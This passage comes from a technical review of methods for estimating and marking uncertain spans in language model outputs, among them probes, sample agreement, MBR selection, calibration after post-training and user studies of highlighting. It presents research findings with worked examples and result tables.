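- **Stated confidence.** The model rereads its program, reasons about it, and gives each line a number between 0 and 1.
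- **Probes.** A probe is a small network that takes a language model's internal representation of a text as input. Gros and Devanbu trained probes on the labelled lines to predict which ones needed repair.

GPT-4o's internal representations are not public, so the probes for code it generated used the representations of a Qwen model that had processed the same code. One version used a model with only 0.5 billion parameters.

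### The Brier skill score

Gros and Devanbu's main measure is based on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result. With $p_i$ for the confidence in line $i$, and $o_i$ equal to 1 if the line is right and 0 if it is wrong,

$$B = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - o_i)^2$$

A low Brier score is easy to get when nearly all lines are right. The skill score therefore compares it with the score for giving every line the same probability, namely the overall share $b$ of lines that are right. That score is $b(1-b)$, so

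$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{B}{b(1-b)}$$

Suppose eight lines in ten are right. Assigning every line a confidence of 0.8 yields a Brier score of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and a skill of 0. Assigning 0.9 to the eight right lines and 0.5 to the two wrong ones yields a Brier score of (8 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.25) / 10 = 0.058 and a skill of 0.64. A perfect forecast has a skill of 1. A negative skill means the confidences are worse than the flat 0.8. Gros and Devanbu mention a skill of 0.05 as a conventional mark of a useful forecast in other fields.

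A method can rank lines well and still have negative skill because its numbers are too high or too low. Platt scaling corrects this by fitting a curve with two parameters to labelled examples. The table gives the skill for lines of code before and after rescaling.

| Source of confidence | GPT-4o, raw | GPT-4o, rescaled | Qwen, raw | Qwen, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | −0.34 | 0.03 | −1.18 | 0.01 |
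| Five samples | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Stated confidence | −0.18 | 0.17 | −0.72 | 0.10 |
| Probe, 0.5B model | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Probe, 7B model | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

Token probability was almost useless, even after rescaling. Samples and stated confidence contained useful information about where errors were, but only the probes gave numbers that a program could use directly.

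This matters because the rule for asserting or marking a span uses the share of agreeing samples as a probability. For GPT-4o's lines, the confidence from five samples differed from the true frequency by an average of 20 percentage points. A developer who plans to use such shares should first rescale them on labelled examples. Gros and Devanbu did not test R-U-SURE, so the results do not show how its search compares with a simple diff.

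### Probes on unfamiliar code

The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they were trained on problems from the same four datasets as the test. Gros and Devanbu therefore also trained them on three datasets and tested them on the fourth. The table gives the rescaled skill for GPT-4o's lines. The first three datasets contain self-contained exercises, and RepoCod contains functions from popular GitHub projects.

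| Dataset | Token probability | Five samples | Stated confidence | Probe (0.5B), new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| MBPP+ | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| RepoCod | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

No probe for GPT-4o's code scored above 0.08 on a new dataset. On RepoCod, the most realistic of the four datasets, drawing multiple samples worked best for both models (0.19 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Qwen). Stated confidence was the best method on the exercises but had almost no skill on RepoCod.

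The probes' scores may have fallen because the code was unfamiliar, or because the earlier figures pooled all four datasets, which differ greatly in how many lines are wrong. A probe's pooled score could partly reflect detecting which dataset a line came from, which doesn't help when the test contains a single dataset. Either way, a probe is likely to do much worse on a new kind of project than the pooled figures suggest.

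Samples did worst on HumanEval+, where GPT-4o solved 85% of the problems. When most programs are right, most differences between samples are probably harmless, and a diff cannot distinguish these from errors.

The probes did learn something that applies beyond code. Gros and Devanbu took a probe trained only on code and tested it on 1,200 answers in ordinary language, some containing false statements. It scored a right answer above a wrong one 72% of the time. But its skill was only 0.07, and it needed rescaling on labelled answers to reach that.

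### Predicting the samples' disagreement in one pass

Gros and Devanbu's probes need examples of repaired code. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SPANUQ*, trained a probe for prose without any such labels. Their probe, SpanUQ, learns to predict how much a model's samples would disagree about each claim, so the samples are needed only for training. They prepared the training data in four steps:

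1. Have the model answer a question by greedy search, and draw 20 more samples.
2. Use another language model to split the greedy answer into claims and record where each one stands in the text.
3. For each claim and each sample, have that model judge whether the sample supports the claim, contradicts it or does not mention it.
4. Give the claim an uncertainty of

$$u = \frac{\text{contradicting samples}}{\text{supporting samples} + \text{contradicting samples}}$$

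If 12 samples support a claim, 4 contradict it and 4 do not mention it, the uncertainty is 4/16 = 0.25. Excluding the samples that do not mention the claim matters in prose, where an answer may omit a fact simply because the answer is short. R-U-SURE's edit distance would count such an omission as disagreement.

The data covered 20,000 questions and about 293,000 claims. The finished probe takes the model's internal representation of an answer, finds the claims in it and gives each an uncertainty. In a biography of the actor John Derek, it assigned an uncertainty of 0.94 to an invented birth name and 0.03 to a set of accurate facts about his career. It also made mistakes, such as assigning 0.09 to a statement about President Kennedy sending federal troops in an answer about the University of Alabama, even though 71% of the samples that took a position on the statement had contradicted it.

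The table gives two results for answers by Qwen3-14B. The first is the probability that the method ranks a claim the samples mostly contradicted as more doubtful than one they mostly supported, where 0.5 is chance. The second is the share of wrong claims that remained after removing the most doubtful fifth of claims. For this result, five people checked 2,000 claims against outside sources and found 18.6% of them wrong.

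| Method | Ranking of claims | Wrong claims remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.593 | 16.4% |
| Token entropy | 0.603 | 15.2% |
| SelfCheckGPT, ten samples | 0.808 | 16.1% |
| Simple probe, told where the claims are | 0.881 | 12.8% |
| SpanUQ | 0.939 | 10.5% |

Token entropy measures how widely the model's probabilities were spread over possible next tokens. It did poorly here, as token probability did on code.

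The first column shows how well each method reproduces the verdicts derived from the samples, which is what SpanUQ was trained to do. The second column is more informative because people judged the claims. About 19 of every 100 claims are wrong. Removing the 20 that SpanUQ rates most doubtful leaves about 8 wrong claims among the other 80. SpanUQ therefore finds about 55% of the errors, and about half of the claims it flags are wrong.

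The comparison with SelfCheckGPT does not show that a single pass is better than sampling, because SelfCheckGPT gives the whole answer one score and so cannot separate a wrong claim from a right one in the same answer. A fairer comparison is with the uncertainties calculated from the 20 samples. Based on the error rates that Zhang and colleagues report for each level of uncertainty, removing the 20% of claims that the samples contradicted most would leave about 6.5% of the remaining claims wrong. SpanUQ leaves 10.5% wrong, though its single pass avoids most of the computation that sampling needs.

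Even comparing samples missed many errors. About a quarter of the wrong claims had an uncertainty below 0.2, which means that nearly all the samples that supported or contradicted the claim supported it. A probe trained on the samples' agreement learns to treat these claims as safe.

### Choosing among proposed sets of marks

So far, the marks have come from comparing versions of the output. Another approach is to repeatedly ask a language model to mark the errors in a finished text, then use MBR selection to choose one set of marks. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* applies this to translations. Each candidate is a complete set of marked errors, with each error labelled major or minor.

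The choice of similarity measure is again important. The usual one is F1 in its ordinary sense, calculated over characters. If one set of marks is empty, F1 is zero for any set that is not, whether it marks one comma or the entire text. The paper therefore proposes a softer measure. Let $v_c$ list the severity of the candidate's mark on each character (1 for major, 0.5 for minor and 0 for none), let $v_r$ do the same for the pseudo-reference, and let $L$ be the number of characters. With $\lVert v \rVert$ for the sum of the absolute values in a list,

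$$P = 1 - \frac{\lVert v_c - v_r \rVert}{L + \lVert v_c \rVert}, \qquad R = 1 - \frac{\lVert v_c - v_r \rVert}{L + \lVert v_r \rVert}$$

SoftF1 is the harmonic mean of $P$ and $R$. If a candidate marks five characters of a 100-character translation as a minor error and the pseudo-reference marks none, F1 is 0 and SoftF1 is about 0.98.

The test used four language models and human annotations of translations in three language pairs, with up to 256 proposed sets of marks per translation. The table compares the most probable set with the one that MBR selection chose using SoftF1. Both scores in the table measure agreement with the human marks.

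| Model | SoftF1, most probable | SoftF1, MBR | F1, most probable | F1, MBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.919 | 0.932 | 0.531 | 0.513 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.926 | 0.938 | 0.545 | 0.553 |
| Phi-4 | 0.921 | 0.938 | 0.549 | 0.558 |
| Mistral Large | 0.905 | 0.934 | 0.427 | 0.494 |

SoftF1 improved for all four models, but it was also the measure used for selection, and the paper acknowledges that this favours the method. F1 rose by a large amount for Mistral and a small amount for two other models, but fell for Llama.

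SoftF1 can also give a high score to marks that miss every error. If people mark ten characters of a 100-character translation as a major error, an empty set of marks still scores about 0.90. The scores in the table are therefore less impressive than they look. The utility in R-U-SURE's tests can also give a high score to marks that would not help anyone find the errors, but with SoftF1 the problem is too few marks.

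The number of marks gives some independent evidence that MBR selection reduced over-marking but did not eliminate it. Human annotators marked about 24,500 errors, 37% of them major. Llama's most probable sets of marks contained 37,600, half of them major, and the sets chosen by MBR contained 33,200, 39% of them major.

The 256 proposals usually included a much better set than the one MBR selected. Using the human marks to choose among Llama's proposals would have raised SoftF1 to 0.981 and F1 to 0.811. Increasing the number of proposals to 1,024 barely improved the MBR choices, so the limit is how well the proposals represent human judgement.

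### Cost and access

The accuracy figures in the table come from different tests, so only the skill scores can be compared. The skill scores are the rescaled, pooled scores for lines of code.

| Method | Extra work per output | Access to the model | Preparation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Almost none | Probabilities | A few labelled examples | Skill 0.01–0.03 |
| Stated confidence | One more reply, about 400 tokens | Text only | A few labelled examples | Skill 0.10–0.17 |
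| Five samples and a diff | Five more outputs | Text only | A few labelled examples | Skill 0.13 |
| R-U-SURE | 31 samples and a search | Text only | None | Marks 86% of code needing edits and 38% of the rest |
| Probe for code | One pass through a small model | Text only, if another model supplies the representations | About 1,000 labelled programs | Skill 0.19–0.33, but at most 0.08 for GPT-4o on new datasets |
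| SpanUQ | Less than 3% more time | Internal representations | 20 samples for each of 20,000 questions | Finds about 55% of errors by flagging a fifth of claims |
| MBR among sets of marks | Up to 256 sets, or one after training | Text only | None, or training on MBR choices | F1 0.49–0.56 |

Extra computation does not always mean a longer wait. A program can draw several samples in parallel, but it can only get a model's confidence rating after the output is finished. An editor could also show the output immediately and add the marks a moment later.

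Preparing SpanUQ took about 40 hours of processor time on advanced chips and $1,000 in fees for the judging model, plus three to nine hours of training. A developer has to repeat this for each model, since a probe works only with the internal representations it was trained on. These requirements are small for a company that answers millions of questions with one model. A probe makes less sense for someone who switches models every few months or uses a commercial model whose internal representations are not available. Several sampled outputs and a modest set of labelled examples are a more practical starting point for them, particularly on code unlike the public benchmarks.

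## When the samples agree and are wrong

MBR selection and span marking both rest on the same argument:

1. The model's samples are spread over the possible answers in the same way as the right answers are.
2. Therefore, an output that does well on average across the samples will do well on average for users.

The inference is sound. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and the model misplaces a share $d$ of its probability, the expected utility is off by at most $d$, apart from sampling error. The weak point is the premise that the model's probabilities are accurate. Johnson and colleagues make this a condition of R-U-SURE, whose marks should be useful "as long as the language model is well calibrated". They expect a model trained to predict people's files to give a high probability to any file a person might write. This is a good reason to expect the wanted text among the samples, but a weaker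 reason to expect every common sample to be wanted.

For questions with one right answer, the premise means that the model is calibrated about answers.

### The same mistake in every sample

Suppose all ten samples place the inspection at the Hull depot, but it is actually in Leeds. The program calculates an agreement of 1 and states that the inspection is at the depot. It estimates the value of including that claim as 1, but the actual value is −1. Drawing 100 samples would only increase the program's confidence in the wrong location.

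Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. They counted a wrong greedy answer as self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning. Across Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, other errors became much rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Comparing samples may therefore miss a larger share of the errors in larger models. They sampled at temperature 0.5, however, and fewer errors would be self-consistent at temperature 1.

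They also tested ways to detect both kinds of error. Semantic entropy groups samples by meaning and measures how widely the samples spread across the groups. The table gives the probability that a method ranks a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one, averaged over four models and two question sets.

| Method | Errors that vary between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
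| Probability of the answer | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model whether the answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe trained on the other set of questions | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Semantic entropy fails almost by definition, since it is zero when all the samples agree and no right answer can score lower. The other rows are more informative because those methods also did worse on self-consistent errors, even though they do not compare samples.

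*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents that models can give confident wrong answers even when they have the correct knowledge.

### Differences that do not matter

The premise can also fail when samples differ but none is wrong, as when they give a variable different names. Suppose 40% of samples call a variable `total` and the others use names that would suit the programmer equally well. R-U-SURE gives `total` a probability of 0.4, which is how often the model uses the name, and marks it. The programmer would have accepted `total`, so the mark is needless and lowers the value from 1 to 0.7.

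Grouping answers by meaning removes much of this variation. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to group answers before counting them. Grouping does not help when good answers have different meanings. If the question is about a digit of π, one answer may be that it is 7 and another that it is odd, and both may be right. A program can allow for this by counting only contradictions as disagreement, as in the training data for SpanUQ.

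### Agreement after post-training

A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers then post-train it with example answers, people's preferences or rewards for good answers. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on how post-training affects agreement among samples, drawing 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1. When base models gave short answers without reasoning first, the share of samples with the most common meaning nearly always matched how often that answer was right. Post-trained models were often overconfident, meaning that this share was higher than how often the answer was right.

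Nakkiran and colleagues explain the difference by what each kind of training rewards. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives its favourite 70% of the time, although it is right only 60% of the time. Training to predict text minimises the average of $-\log p$ for the right answer. Lowering the 70% to 60% reduces this average from 0.696 to 0.673, so training pushes the model towards calibration. Now suppose the model gets one point for each right answer. Giving its favourite with probability $c$ earns an average of

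$$0.6c + 0.4(1-c) = 0.4 + 0.2c$$

which is highest when $c = 1$. Unless something else in the training holds it back, the model should always give the same answer.

The calibration argument also requires that the model can predict, before it starts writing, how often it will give each answer, which is hard when it has to reason first. On school maths problems, base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many samples disagreed with it, so a program would mark too much.

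*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 22,267 factual questions to compare five models before and after post-training. An answer counted as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confident answers that were wrong, before | Confident answers that were wrong, after |
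|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.3% | 41.6% | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.9% | 37.9% | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% | 45.6% | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 57.7% | 47.6% | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 51.0% | 43.4% | 3.7% | 23.5% |

Huang and colleagues drew ten more samples for each confident error by the post-trained models. For 68.4% of the errors, all ten samples gave the same invented name. Semantic entropy ranked right and wrong answers correctly 78% of the time for base models but only 51% of the time, close to chance, after post-training. Part of the change comes from the prompts, because the base models were given worked examples and the post-trained ones a chat format. Without the chat format, the three post-trained models tested still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions.

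Agreement and accuracy can also rise together. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through its training. On school maths problems, single-answer accuracy rose from 56% for the base model to 93% for the reasoning version. Voting over 16 samples added 24 percentage points for the base model but only 0.4 for the reasoning version. Much of the lost variety was wrong answers. But on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, voting made every version less accurate.

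The results probably differ because post-training can teach a method for solving maths problems but adds few obscure facts. If so, high agreement is better evidence that the answer to a sum is correct than that a little-known birthplace is. The models tested are all fairly small open models. Larger commercial models are harder to test because developers seldom release the versions that existed before post-training.

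Karouzos and colleagues also found that variety of wording held steady or increased while variety of meaning fell. In stories by the reasoning model, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, and a measure of varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. After post-training, a program that compares words could therefore mark more harmless differences, while one that compares meanings would find fewer differences overall.

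Some researchers have changed the training. Huang and colleagues limited how far preference training can widen the gap between preferred and rejected answers. With this limit, Mistral 7B made 850 fewer confident errors than with standard preference training, a reduction of 35.3%, but about 1,560 remained. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) proposes training models to vary their answers when they are unsure. In its pilot study, about 12% of a Llama model's hallucinations were identical in all ten samples.

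Rescaling agreement scores using labelled examples is simpler, but it cannot distinguish between answers with the same score. If unanimous answers are right 90% of the time, rescaling gives all of them a probability of 0.9, including the wrong ones.

### Ambiguity and ignorance

Suppose half the samples date the inspection to 14 May and half to 21 May. There may be two inspections and the user has not specified which one, in which case the program should ask the user or give both dates. Or there may be only one and the model lacks the information to date it, and then someone has to look up the date.

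*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow et al., 2024) uses a coin to explain why samples cannot distinguish randomness in the outcome from a gap in the model's knowledge. A model may predict heads with a probability of 50% because it has learned that the coin is fair, or because it cannot tell whether the coin is biased towards heads or tails. About half its samples will be heads either way. More samples give a better estimate of the 50% but do not reveal the reason for it.

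The value of a mark depends on the reason for the doubt. A programmer can often settle a doubt about what they want at a glance, but a reader who does not know a date has to find a source. Checking the date takes longer, so $\alpha$ should be lower and $\beta$ higher.

If developers know where an ambiguity lies, they can model it separately, as Daheim and Gurevych do with tutoring strategies. Their expected-utility rule raised the average score of tutoring replies from 0.858 to 0.892, but the classifier behind it predicted the teacher's strategy correctly only 47.3% of the time. Good teachers may disagree that much, or the classifier may be poor. The data can't distinguish these explanations because they contain only one teacher's choice for each case. Daheim and Gurevych therefore want researchers to collect several answers per case.

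### Learning from pairs of answers

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues found that two answers per request are enough to estimate what a model does not know. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect two independent answers to each request from people who know the subject.
2. Train a model to predict one answer from the request, and the other from the request and the answer it has already seen.
3. For a new request $x$, generate an answer $y$ and note its probability, $p(y \mid x)$.
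4. Show the model $y$ as if an expert had written it, and note the probability that another expert would give the same answer, $p(y \mid y, x)$.
5. Divide the probability from step 3 by the one from step 4:

$$C(y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid y, x)}$$

A model that already knows how experts would answer gains nothing from seeing an answer, so $C$ is 1. A model that lacks the information will copy from the expert (the "cheating" in the title), which makes $C$ smaller.

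Suppose the model has no information about a digit of π, and experts word their answers in five equally likely ways. The model gives each wording of "It is 7" a probability of 1/10 × 1/5 = 0.02. Given that an expert has answered 7, only the wording remains uncertain and the probability rises to 0.2, so $C$ is 0.1. Now suppose the model has learned the digit and there are 50 equally likely true replies. Each again has a probability of 0.02, but conditioning on one does not change this, so $C$ is 1. $C$ therefore distinguishes the two cases even though the generation probability is the same in both.

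If the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, the chance that no expert would give $y$ is, on average, at most $1 - C$. In the example, this bound is 0.9, which is exactly the chance that the digit is not 7. A program can keep such answers below 5% by responding only when $C$ is at least 0.95.

The same two probabilities estimate the squared error in $p(y \mid x)$:

$$V(y) = p(y \mid x)\,\bigl[p(y \mid y, x) - p(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

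Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 90% of the time or one that lands heads 10% of the time. The probability of heads is 0.5 before seeing a toss and 0.82 after seeing one head. $V$ is therefore 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16, which is the square of 0.4, the distance from 0.5 to either possible value.

Johnson and colleagues tested this estimate on small images, some of them ambiguous, that had each been labelled by more than 50 people. With the better of their two networks, the estimated error was 0.054 and the true error 0.052. On a harder version with scrambled images, the figures were 0.153 and 0.150. The usual alternative is to train several networks and measure how much they disagree. With eight networks, the disagreement was 0.014 on both versions, although the true errors were 0.053 and 0.148.

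They also trained a small language model on true statements about digits of π. The share of false statements was usually no higher than $1 - C$. When they filtered outputs by $C$, the rate of false statements was similar to or lower than when they filtered by probability or by the size of groups of outputs with the same meaning. However, $C$ exceeded 10,000 for some malformed outputs, although it cannot exceed 1 in a calibrated model.

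The method needs paired answers from independent experts, which ordinary training text rarely provides. It also measures only what the model lacks compared with them. If the experts share a misconception, a model that has learned it gets a $C$ of 1.

### Averaging over several sets of parameters

Training produces one set of parameters, but other sets might fit the data about as well and give different answers where data are scarce. Daheim and colleagues account for this uncertainty in MBR selection by averaging over $K$ plausible sets. They either learn a mean and a variance for each parameter in a single training run and sample the sets from the resulting distribution, or train $K$ models separately. Separate training takes $K$ times as much computation but can reach more varied solutions.

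One way of combining the models uses their complete outputs. With $p_k$ for the probabilities from parameter set $k$, the rule is

$$c^* = \arg\max_{c} \sum_{y} \left[\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(y \mid x)\right] u(c, y)$$

The program estimates it by drawing samples from every model, pooling them and running ordinary MBR selection. With four models and ten samples each, this takes about 1,600 comparisons. The program can reduce that to about 400 by comparing each sample only with others from the same model and then adding up the scores of identical texts. Both versions need only text, so they also work with commercial models.

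The other way averages the models' probabilities for each token while the program writes:

$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Averaging the models' token probabilities can give a different result from pooling their samples. Suppose one model always writes "Anna Berg" and another always writes "Clara Dahl". If their samples are pooled, half will read "Anna Berg" and half "Clara Dahl". With token averaging, "Anna" has a probability of 0.5. If the second model still gives "Dahl" a probability of 1 after "Anna", a quarter of the samples will read "Anna Dahl", which neither model would have written alone. Token averaging also requires access to the probabilities and running all the models together, but it needs fewer comparisons.

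The table shows results for pooled samples from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model fine-tuned for each task. Every column used the same number of comparisons. FactCC measures whether a summary is consistent with its article.

| Task | One set of parameters | Four sets from one run | Four separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German (BLEU) | 19.73 | 20.89 | 21.24 |
| Turkish to English (BLEU) | 15.27 | 15.66 | 15.63 |
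| News summaries (ROUGE) | 33.04 | 33.39 | 33.37 |
| News summaries (FactCC) | 23.56 | 26.07 | 27.40 |
| Dialogue summaries (ROUGE) | 46.17 | 46.40 | 46.71 |
| Restaurant descriptions (ROUGE) | 68.74 | 69.36 | 69.56 |

The gains are consistent but mostly small. On news summaries, a single model trained in the ordinary way scored slightly higher than any column, with 33.63 on ROUGE and 27.50 on FactCC.

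The gains depended on how much the models differed. For German-to-English translation models trained from scratch, with candidates from beam search, four parameter sets from one training run scored 35.8 BLEU, no better than the 36.1 of a single set, while four from separate runs scored 38.3. Daheim and colleagues measured diversity by how little the models' greedy outputs overlapped, and found that quality rose with diversity. Drawing parameters from a wider distribution, or using versions saved at different points in one run, could also help without further training.

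Averaging can correct mistakes caused by chance variation in one training run, but not an error that all the models learned from the same data. The eight image networks show how little such models may disagree when they are wrong.

### Sampling from different models

Models from different companies may share fewer mistakes. When Daheim and colleagues pooled samples from prompted models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters, the BLEU score for German-to-English translation rose from 24.6 for the average single model to 26.7 with two models and 29.1 with three. The baseline is the average model, not the best one, and the larger pools also contained more samples.

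A second model can expose many of the first model's errors, but its agreement is weaker evidence than an independent opinion would be. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors were also self-consistent errors for Llama 3.1 70B. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on one leaderboard and found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 9.6% is a share of all Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that the larger Llama model got right, while the 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong.

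Averaging forecasts from different models may add little accuracy. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. If their errors are equally large, averaging the three forecasts reduces the squared error by only 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent. Some correlation is unavoidable because an unlikely event surprises every forecaster, but the paper cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

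Adding models can make a vote worse. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Tan and colleagues use a second model without voting. They feed it the first model's answer and train a probe on its internal representation to help judge whether the answer is right. For self-consistent errors, this raised the average in the last row of the earlier table from 0.75 to 0.83. The method requires labelled answers for training and still misranks about one pair in six.

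### Checking against sources

Looking up an answer adds evidence that the models' samples do not contain, so it can expose an error that every model shares. It works only if the program finds the right source and reads it correctly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which commercial legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still gave wrong answers 17% to 33% of the time.

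Asking a model to name its sources does not replace consulting them. When Manrique and colleagues tested 15 models on Colombian law without internet access, only about half of the legal rules the models cited were correct. The rest were the wrong rule or did not exist.

A program can reduce lookups by checking only some spans, but if it chose them only by disagreement, it would miss the errors that all samples share. It should also check spans where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as doses, dates and legal citations, even when every sample agrees. Checking a source does not resolve ambiguity. If there are two inspections, a calendar can confirm both dates, but the program still has to ask the user which inspection they meant.

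## What people do with marked spans

The scores for asserting and marking are based on the assumption that people check the marked spans and rely on the rest. Even accurate marks help little if people ignore them, and they can do harm if they lead people to trust unmarked mistakes. Johnson and colleagues report no trial of R-U-SURE with programmers, so the evidence about users comes from experiments with other kinds of marks.

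### Programmers and highlighted code

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, gave 30 programmers at a large US technology company three short Python tasks. Codex had already written a faulty solution to each one. The programmers had up to ten minutes per task to correct the code and could run automatic tests at any time. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with highlights on tokens that had a low generation probability, and one with highlights on tokens that people were likely to edit.

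To predict the edits, Vasconcelos and colleagues had asked nine other programmers to repair the same solutions, with six people on each. The team highlighted the tokens that at least four of the six had changed. They then set the threshold for generation probability at 0.694, so that both methods highlighted about 200 characters across the three tasks.

| Result | No highlights | Generation probability | Predicted edits |
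|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time (minutes) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Reached the time limit | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens kept | – | 74% | 35% |
| Other tokens kept | 79% | 81% | 87% |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Programmers were significantly faster when highlights were based on predicted edits than when they were based on generation probabilities, but the speed advantage over having no highlights was only borderline significant. The time limit probably made the measured difference smaller. The differences in tests passed were not significant, so the study does not show that highlights led to better code.

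Highlighting the tokens that programmers were predicted to edit changed what they edited. They kept 54% of these tokens when they were not highlighted and 35% when they were. Highlighting tokens with low generation probabilities made almost no difference, as programmers kept 77% of them without highlights and 74% with highlights. Many of the low-probability highlights fell on correct code, such as the words "class" and "return", or on new variable names, where the model could have chosen many other names.

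The predicted edits came from people who had already repaired the same code, and no program has that information about a new suggestion. The study therefore shows what near-ideal marks can do. A company could train a model on records of past edits, but the model would probably predict edits less accurately. It would also miss mistakes that programmers habitually overlook, because the records would contain no edits to them.

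Programmers rated even these highlights only neutral for usefulness. Some complained that a highlight showed them where to look but not whether to delete, add or rewrite code. Across all three versions, people with less than a year of Python experience passed 8% of the tests, compared with 52% for those with more than five years. Highlighting an error saves little time for someone who can't work out how to fix it.

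### Errors outside the marks

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Marks are meant to reduce it by directing attention to the doubtful parts, but people may then stop scrutinising the rest. Several of the programmers told Vasconcelos and colleagues that they took a lack of highlights as a sign that the code was correct.

The editing data do not confirm this. Highlighting predicted edits made programmers edit the marked tokens more, with no clear effect on the others. Programmers kept 87% of the unmarked tokens when they saw these highlights, and a rough calculation from the reported averages suggests that they kept about the same share of those tokens without highlights. The reported figure for programmers without highlights is lower, at 79%, because it covers all tokens, including those most in need of editing.

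On one task, programmers may have relied too much on the highlights, though there were far too few of them to be sure. The solution added an unnecessary zero to every result and also failed to handle one special case, which the tests did not cover. The predicted edits highlighted the zero but not the special case, because there was no code for it to highlight. Three of the nine programmers who saw this highlight removed the zero and missed the special case, compared with two of the eleven who saw no highlights. Those three submitted their code after 6.8 minutes on average, and those two after 7.5.

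R-U-SURE can place an empty mark where code is likely to be missing, which might have helped here. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest a similar remedy, a margin note beside the line where something may be missing. Either would work only if the program detected the gap, and the samples would contain no evidence of a gap if they all left out the special case.

### Highlighting doubtful text

Experiments on prose have had mixed results. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people without medical jobs to answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Each person saw answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong, and could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The other groups saw a single score for the answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words.

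| Display | Agreed with the model | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Score for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Shading words made people more likely to agree with the model. Agreement rose from 83% to 89% when the model was right and from 52% to 57% when it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. None of the displays improved accuracy.

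People who saw a score for each step agreed with the model no more often than people who saw no scores, but they searched the web for only 25% of questions, compared with 34%, and clicked fewer links. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the scores as a substitute for outside checking. That would undermine marking, whose value depends on the user consulting something other than the model.

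The experiment cannot show that marking words is worse than marking larger units, because the shading came from generation probabilities, which are poor at locating errors, while the other two displays used the model's stated confidence. The higher agreement may mean that the many unshaded words reassured people, as Villavicencio and colleagues believe. But the researchers recorded only whether people accepted the whole answer, so the data don't show whether the accepted errors were in shaded or unshaded words.

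Highlights can also make people too cautious. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested highlighting of uncertain text on law school admission questions and numerical estimates. According to a summary of the results in a later study by Warren and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers but also rejected more correct ones. Bo, Wan and Anderson warn that results from one task may not carry over to another.

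### Marking compared with leaving out

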